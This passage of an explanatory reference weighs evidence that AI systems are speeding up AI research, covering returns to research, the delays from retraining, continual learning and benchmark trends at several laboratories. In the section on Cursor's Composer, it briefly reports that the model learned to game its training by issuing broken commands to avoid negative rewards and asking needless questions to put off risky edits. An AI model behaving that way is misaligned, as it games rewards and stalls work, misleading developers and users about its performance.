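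Eth and Davidson begin with complete automation. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and no other work can substitute for these, research can become at most ten times as fast, even with all the human researchers working on that tenth.

Tadepalli replies that the human share need not reach zero if it shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it is shrinking, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. Tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, so each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems do about 60% of the work that still required people. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two.

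In this model, an explosion requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. The returns to capability measure how quickly AI takes over the research tasks that still need people, and the returns to efficiency measure how quickly the supply of AI labour grows on a fixed stock of chips. Both matter because improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks, while improving efficiency alone adds AI researchers without reducing the share of tasks that people must do.

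The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs only span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

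Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws, so hard-to-automate tasks look like a weaker objection than diminishing returns. This conclusion depends on research tasks being similar to METR's. The calculation assumes that an AI model can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but a short decision about which project to pursue might be harder to automate than a week of programming. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it does not address the two previous objections.

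### How strong the feedback loop is now

AI systems already do part of the research, so the feedback loop exists in a weaker form. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength by multiplying three quantities: how much research improves software, how much better software improves the models, and how much better models increase research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even if the number of chips and staff stays fixed.

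They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so they take r to be about 1. They also estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress can sustain itself only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort, so each point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort.

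They take the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when the benefits of coding assistants were still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software raises research effort by just under 50%, which is not enough.

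The result is sensitive to r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, a doubling of software would sustain itself if it raised research effort by 44%, and the loop would already be just above the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only one input to research. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

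Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose AI systems can optimise only the part of training that accounts for half its cost. Eliminating that cost would double efficiency, but further progress would depend on the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. The loop might also accelerate progress only in abilities useful for AI research, such as optimising code.

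Revenue could strengthen the loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Calculations that assume a fixed supply of chips leave this out. The revenue loop would be slower than one that runs through software alone, though, because new chips and data centres take time to build.

### Erdil's position

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote some of the estimates of r that Eth and Davidson used. In a debate published in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil did not dispute that a software feedback loop could exist, but doubted that it would continue on fixed compute and a roughly fixed stock of real data for many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20% and said the evidence did not justify high confidence in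 it. According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gave more than 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, takes a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

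Erdil's estimate of 10–20% is less sceptical than it may sound, because it also has to account for the chance that AI automates AI research within three years. Davidson and Houlden assume this has already happened when they give about a 20% chance to ten years of progress in one year.

How long r stays above 1 may matter as much as whether it starts there. Davidson and Houlden mention an earlier argument by Erdil and Barnett that a software explosion would last for no more than one order of magnitude of progress. With an r of 1.25, a tenfold improvement in software would make progress only about 60% faster than at the start. An improvement of five orders of magnitude at the same r would make progress ten times as fast.

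## Whether retraining from scratch would prevent acceleration

One objection to acceleration is that training time limits the speed of the feedback loop, because a better training method doesn't help AI research until a developer has trained a model with it. Training a leading model takes about three months, so a developer that trains a new model after each round of improvements gets at most four generations a year, however many ideas its AI researchers produce.

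A fixed training time would not rule out acceleration, because each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the last. But it would limit how much progress could fit into a few months. Tom Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a March 2025 Forethought research note that he describes as rough, and concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

### Spending efficiency gains on shorter runs

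In Davidson's simpler calculation, researchers first improve the software and then train a new model with it. When he ignores the training step, his median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With the training step included, doubling the pace means halving both research time and training time. Five doublings of software still halve the research time, and halving the training time takes one more. Normally, a developer uses a doubling to train a better model in the same time, but it could instead train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

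Retraining from scratch always adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, so it matters most when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two. Going from five doublings to six is like lowering r, the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 1.2. In general, retraining changes r to 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 whenever r is, so on this calculation it can never turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

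The calculation is pessimistic in one way, since researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains. But it assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and after five halvings a 90-day run would have to finish in under three days. Training is a long sequence of updates to the weights, and each has to finish before the next begins. Halving the number of updates halves the length of the run, but halving the arithmetic in each update may save less time, because the chips still have to exchange their results every time. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips.

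### A simulation with a 100-day training run

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet simulation that begins just after a developer has used 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI system that can do all AI research. At that point, algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times today's pace.

In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research, and every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, research and further training each get half the compute. The AI system's productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute.

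Further training makes little difference at first. At the original efficiency, half the compute adds only 0.5% a day to the original 100 days of training. Even with improving algorithms, the total grows only 1.6-fold in 60 days and 2.5-fold in 100. Then the loop takes hold, and after 200 days the total has grown 13-fold. (The note's text gives 100-fold for day 200, which does not match its table.)

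Davidson measured how long each version takes to reach infinitely good software, the mathematical end point of the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day initial run | With retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
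| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The bottom row also assumes a faster start, with software initially doubling in half a month instead of 1.1 to 1.4 months. Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long with a 100-day initial run, and 2 to 2.5 times as long with a 30-day one. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or developers gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining. Those include better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run an existing model, which all take effect immediately.

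The simulation adds new training to the old total, which amounts to perfect reuse of the weights (an α of 1), so the developer does not really start from scratch. A developer that started from random weights with half its chips would need 200 days to match the original model at the original efficiency, or 50 days with algorithms four times as efficient. Ege Erdil built a version of the simulation that requires retraining from scratch, but Davidson's note does not give its results. The extra delay from retraining would be largest at the beginning, because the original training soon becomes a small part of the total.

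### Sudden or gradual automation

The two-step calculation gives a delay of about 20%, while the simulation gives a threefold delay. They differ because the simulation assumes that training still takes 100 days when software progress is already ten times as fast as today. In the two-step calculation, the developer shortens its runs as progress speeds up, so by then a 100-day run would take about ten days. The simulation therefore applies if AI research is automated suddenly and unexpectedly, and the two-step calculation applies if it is automated gradually.

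So far automation has been gradual, but training runs have grown longer. Developers may have had no reason to shorten them, since software has not improved fast enough to make a run of several months outdated before it ends. They have also found ways to make progress between pretraining runs, as OpenAI apparently did by reusing GPT-4o's base model.

### Training one model without restarting

A developer could also avoid new training runs by continuing an existing one indefinitely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, describes a company doing this in January 2027. Its model, Agent-2, trains almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day the company updates the weights using data generated by the previous day's version. In the scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of the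 company's algorithmic progress.

Continuous training would save less time than one might expect. In Davidson's simulation, the developer can already build on the old weights, and the explosion still takes 16 months when the pace doubles every three doublings. The delay comes from the amount of new training a model needs to improve noticeably after it has already been trained for 100 days. Daily updates would be faster only if a day's training could improve the model by much more than you would expect from its share of the compute. Well-chosen practice on research tasks might improve research skills that much.

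The old architecture would also become outdated sooner in a fast feedback loop. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, they would be eight times as efficient after three months. Suppose a developer with fixed compute decided every three months whether to continue training its model or restart. By Barnett's formula, it should keep the old weights only if the old architecture achieved more than 87.5% of the new methods' efficiency. The developer could also keep updating the current model while training its replacement on some of the chips. Research would not have to pause, but both models would train more slowly.

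### Continual learning in 2026

Keeping one model in training indefinitely requires continual learning, the ability to improve through experience without losing useful earlier abilities. Besides loss of plasticity, the main obstacle is forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that in 1989 researchers traced forgetting to new training overwriting weights that earlier tasks also used. By 2017, others had tried replay, protecting the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adding new parts to the network.

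Opinions differ on how serious forgetting still is. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that replay came to seem impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex, because it relied on storing exact past experiences. But it also cites recent arguments that a model often keeps the knowledge even when its performance on the old task drops. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has a stake in being right because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

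Small experiments suggest that the training method matters. *TSRL* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, at similar performance on the new task. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that meet each situation only once, as they would in real use. Their system stores the agent's attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background. Agents whose weights were updated this way did better in later situations and forgot less than agents that kept their experience only in their input text. Replaying the stored attempts was critical for learning from so few of them. However, the *CLaaS* results come from a single adversarial task.

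In March 2026 Cursor described doing something similar with its commercial coding model, Composer, which it retrains on real users' sessions. It produces a new version every five hours, more often than the fictional Agent-2 is updated. According to daily.dev's summary of the reported gains, Composer 1.5's edits were kept 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

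These improvements are useful but small, and they do not test whether a developer can do without new pretraining. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, still relies on the pretraining of Kimi K2.5.

Most agents learn more simply. Their weights stay frozen, and the software around the model saves notes and reusable procedures for later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* tests how well this works with 120 professional tasks, each a sequence of five related assignments. In one task, an agent maintains a computer chip design. It first lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, then must reuse the list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. An agent that fails an assignment cannot attempt the later ones in that sequence.

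The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. These scores include one revision after feedback on a failed attempt, which raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points.

The scores partly reflect strict marking. Assignments have about 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments. So a low completion rate can come from careless mistakes as well as from failing to learn.

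Notes, unlike weights, can still be used when a developer starts again with a new model. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), stored feedback that one model had collected at work also helped other models, and the transfer worked in both directions. A company could therefore replace its model with one trained from scratch and keep much of the old model's working experience.

### Pooling experience among copies

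A human employee's experience mostly stays with that employee, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and combine what they learn. Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that this could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies would do different jobs throughout the economy and pool their lessons, so a single model would in effect learn every job at once. Patel argued that this model might soon become superintelligent even with no further algorithmic progress.

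Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. He compared instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. A model may pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends, and a written summary leaves out much of what it had learned. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, but he shortened his forecasts in 2026. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved in 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests that agents relying on notes still fall well short of this.

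Pooling experience across copies could give a large jump without lasting acceleration. Suppose 100,000 copies work full time and share everything they learn. After a year, the model has 100,000 years of experience. If the number of copies stays the same, the total grows by another 100,000 years each year, which is a 100% increase in the second year, 50% in the third and only 11% in the tenth. The added experience is worth even less if many copies do similar work, because the thousandth copy to fill in the same tax form will learn little that is new.

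For progress to keep accelerating, the experience would have to increase the rate of learning. A more useful model might attract more customers, who would pay for more copies, but those copies need chips. The copies might also learn to do better AI research. *Continual Learning Exam* similarly distinguishes gathering knowledge from improving the process that gathers it, and uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the latter. An agent that remembers a thousand clients' preferences knows more, but it may not learn the next client's preferences any faster.

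In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list the sharing of experience among the advantages that AI systems have over people, and expect it to grow with more computing power. Copies of a system can exchange recordings of what they saw and did, which a developer can replay in training. The developer can also calculate how each copy's experience would change its weights, average the changes and apply the result to all the copies. This second method avoids the written summaries that Patel distrusts, but it works only while the copies share a design.

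Training on recordings can also mislead a model. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching another agent act may not be enough to learn to make decisions. For example, a recording might show an engineer restarting the right server after a colleague has named it over the phone. If the recording omits the call, a model trained on it may learn to pick a server confidently without finding out which one is faulty. Complete logs from another copy should cause less of this trouble because they include everything that the copy saw.

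Genewein and colleagues use "memetic" self-improvement to mean a broader kind of sharing, in which AI systems reuse any earlier output that saves effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a note. They compare it to human culture, which has made people more capable through textbooks and tools with little genetic change. A developer can also train the next model on these outputs, so the gains can carry over even if that model is trained from scratch. They do not predict how far this would go. Self-improvement might stall if developers cannot produce reliable feedback quickly enough, and it is unclear how much a group of near-identical copies gains from working together.

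Other critics question how much depends on human-like learning. An essay in the Interconnects newsletter rejects the goal of making language models more like people. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that existing models could transform the economy without human-like learning, because businesses would adapt their work to what the models can do.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, thinks reinforcement learning could already work much as human learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but he regards these as differences of degree. He notes that pooling would produce superintelligence less quickly if learning from few examples took a lot of compute, but that the result would be dramatic if it took no more than the human brain uses. Greenblatt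 estimates a human lifetime of thought at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use as much compute as more than 3,000 lifetimes.

Events may also happen in the opposite order to the one Patel described. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AIs doing research in a data centre could first invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. Developers could then gather the data for most jobs in a few months, instead of spending years recording millions of examples of each. Greenblatt likewise expects AI to fully automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans.

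## Whether measured progress is steady or accelerating

If AI systems are already speeding up the research behind their successors, measurements of AI progress should eventually show it. As of December 2026, the measurements conflict. OpenAI's pretraining loss has started to fall about seven times as fast as before, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. But METR's time horizons have been doubling at nearly the same rate since 2024, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up on its internal index in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

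### What each measurement tracks

| Measurement | What it measures | Scale | What a straight line means | Latest trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | How well base models predict unseen code | Average error per token (lower is better) | Equal drops each year, which take slightly rising multiples of effective compute | Falling 0.156 a year since February 2026, 0.022 a year before |
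| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks that models complete half the time | Hours of human work, on a logarithmic axis | A constant doubling time | About a work week, doubling every 3.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Results on many benchmarks combined | Points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | Equal gains in points each year | Rising 14 points a year |
| Google DeepMind's index | Overall capability of Google's models | Points on an internal scale | Equal gains in points each year | Rising about 0.1 points a month |

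Of these scales, only hours of work has a natural unit. To combine results from several mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI used a statistical model in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between a model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Three equal steps in ability might raise a model's chance of solving a given problem from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Each step multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but the steps count as equal only because the statistical model defines them that way. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that capability indices may also be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

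### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from its codebase. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives four of the figures. The last column of the table converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the actual next token.

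| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that the slope changed in February 2026.

A gradual fall in loss can bring an abrupt change in what models achieve. Pachocki reports that important new capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below a loss of about 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when solutions suddenly started arriving one after another.

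Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at the 2026 pace, compared with roughly 1.5 to 2.4 years at the old pace.

Much of the progress does not show up in loss, however. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, almost entirely through post-training and reasoning.

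Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. When a tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.961 instead of 0.913, which would hide about two years of progress at the old pace. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

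A more ordinary explanation for the steep fall is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the slope changed around the time of GPT-5.5, which Brockman described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years, while its stock of chips kept growing. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and scale up several times in quick succession. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

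The scaling law from the beginning of this reference allows a rough check. With an exponent of 0.05, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the loss by about 8% a year. A developer that started from GPT-4's loss of 0.913 in March 2023 and increased its pretraining compute at that rate would have reached about 0.68 by November 2026, even without better algorithms. OpenAI's best released model was at 0.761. Over the whole period, the loss therefore fell by less than the scaling law predicts from the growth in frontier compute, as one would expect if 2026 was a year of catching up. The check is only suggestive, because the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on ordinary text.

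OpenAI's account is similar. According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributes the company's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute, and less so far to automation. Pachocki thinks this could change as soon as 2027, if AI starts producing advances in pretraining as it has in mathematics.

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test data.

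### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Growth in time horizons sped up once, around 2024, and its rate has been steady since. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, compared with seven months on the longer trend. The estimate in November was 3.6 months.

Individual models fit the same pattern. There were about four doublings in the 15 months from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5. There were about four more in the next 15 months, which took the best models to roughly a 40-hour work week. This is fast exponential growth, but the growth rate has not risen since 2024. The recent estimates are imprecise, though, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

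*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that progress sped up because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale. If the acceleration had ended soon, it would have put time horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend and had no further effect. But it has lasted longer, and time horizons have doubled eight times in 30 months. That is nearly four more doublings than the older trend would have produced, which puts time horizons about two years ahead of it. Reinforcement learning may still be the cause, but its effect has been larger than a brief catch-up would produce.

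Other researchers thought growth was already slowing. A February 2026 paper fitted an S-curve to the time-horizon data and put its inflection, the point of fastest growth, in June 2025. A standard S-curve that starts near zero levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling would have been below about 4 hours 35 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

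An S-curve fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon would allow a higher ceiling, but it implies that the doubling time should have lengthened after June 2025, which did not happen. Growth may still level off eventually. The failed forecast mainly shows that the early part of a curve is a poor guide to its ceiling.

Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On three measures (ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics index), the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

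This result favours a one-time change over continuous acceleration, but not decisively. Several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, and Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the difference may be real, because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models most easily. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

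### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of ECI, the team estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

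According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the shares simply add up, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

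The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

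The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation while discussing METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but showed a similar speedup in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the earlier one, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original speed. Instead, each company seems to have sped up only once, about twofold. Anthropic may simply have had its reasoning breakthrough a year after OpenAI.

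This would explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies, and why frontier time horizons have kept doubling at roughly the same rate. It is also consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. But it doesn't refute METR's conclusion about the current pace, which is based partly on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

dprkay redrew METR's public chart in several ways and found that a jump in capability with the Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about twice the old pace. A sequence of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would be a true acceleration, and on this scale it would mean that time horizons were growing faster than exponentially. However, dprkay also considers it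 possible that the whole pattern is noise.

METR's result has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, overall capabilities must advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently meet this threshold. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

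### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind's index rose by about 0.1 points a month for two years, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above this trend. In October, DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more compute and organisational investment and reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

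These statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. AI can do much of this without raising the rate of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more research labour every year to keep its index rising by 0.1 points a month, and AI could be supplying that extra labour.

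The two accounts emphasize different things about the most recent models. Google's October explanation for Argon makes it unlikely that self-improvement was a major cause of the extra gain. Kavukcuoglu spoke more broadly about recent progress and a faster launch schedule, which included four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models.

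Google's data on its programmers show how AI can do more of the work without speeding up researchers by as much. The share of code changes in which AI did at least about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If engineers spend nearly as long directing and correcting the AI as they used to spend writing code, a large increase in AI-written code may save little time. Coding is also only one part of research, and the other parts may be what limits progress.

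Comparing the companies gives some reason to doubt that AI labour alone explains the changes in slope. All three were using AI heavily in research, but Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly in early 2026, and Google had only one model above its trend by October. The comparison is weak because each company uses its own models, which may help researchers to different degrees, and because the three measurements capture different things.

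### Separating reuse from growing compute

Each of these trends combines several causes. Between two generations, a company typically gets more chips, cleans its data, improves its algorithms and does more reinforcement learning. It may also reuse old weights, train on old models' outputs and let AI do more of the research. As the arithmetic of reuse showed, even a carry-over rate above 1 would be barely noticeable while compute was growing fivefold a year.

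Plotting results against compute would be a simple improvement. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's loss curve with training FLOP instead of time on the horizontal axis. If all 13 models fell on one line, more compute would be enough to explain the lower loss. If the newer models fell below the older models' line, OpenAI must also have become more efficient. But the chart would not show whether the efficiency came from people's ideas, better data or help from earlier models.

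To separate those causes, researchers have to vary them independently. Patel and Han (2026) did this for data and model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a typical open training recipe and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different datasets.

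At the largest budget, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. This is slower than the usual estimates of software progress. Patel and Han point out that new model designs may have helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot detect. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have more room for unhelpful material.

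The same design could measure reuse. A laboratory would train one model from scratch, a second from its predecessor's weights and a third partly on its predecessor's outputs, using the same amount of new compute and the same human data for each. The compute saved would give a carry-over rate for each kind of inheritance, and repeating the experiment over several generations would show whether the rates were rising. Published experiments on inheritance cover parts of this at small scale, but no leading laboratory has published such a comparison for its frontier models.

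Research labour is harder to isolate. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网. The models can do more of the work, but these percentages don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. One GPT-6.2 Astra researcher said that a key insight had come from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it isn't clear how much later a person would have had it without Codex, if at all.

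A more informative test would randomly assign similar research teams to the current model or last year's, give them the same compute for experiments, and compare the efficiency of the training methods they produced. The test would also have to count the compute used to run the AI assistants, because when a company speeds up research by running many more copies of a model, some of the gain comes from the chips that run them rather than from a better model. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that spending on AI by the OpenAI researchers who use it most doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each.

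The most direct test would be for a laboratory to keep its total compute fixed for several generations of models. If the models kept improving at the same pace, growth in compute could not be the reason. No frontier company has an incentive to try this now, but the expected slowdown in compute growth will be a rough substitute.

### What forecasters conclude

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, treats the evidence of faster research as a reason to expect much faster progress soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace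 the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, presumably METR's estimate for Anthropic, published five days earlier. Any weakness in that estimate therefore weakens the forecast. If Anthropic merely had its reasoning breakthrough later than OpenAI, its speed-up is weak evidence of how quickly AI will automate the rest of research. If AI assistance caused the speed-up and each better model helps more, the pace should keep rising. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of such compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this alarming and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

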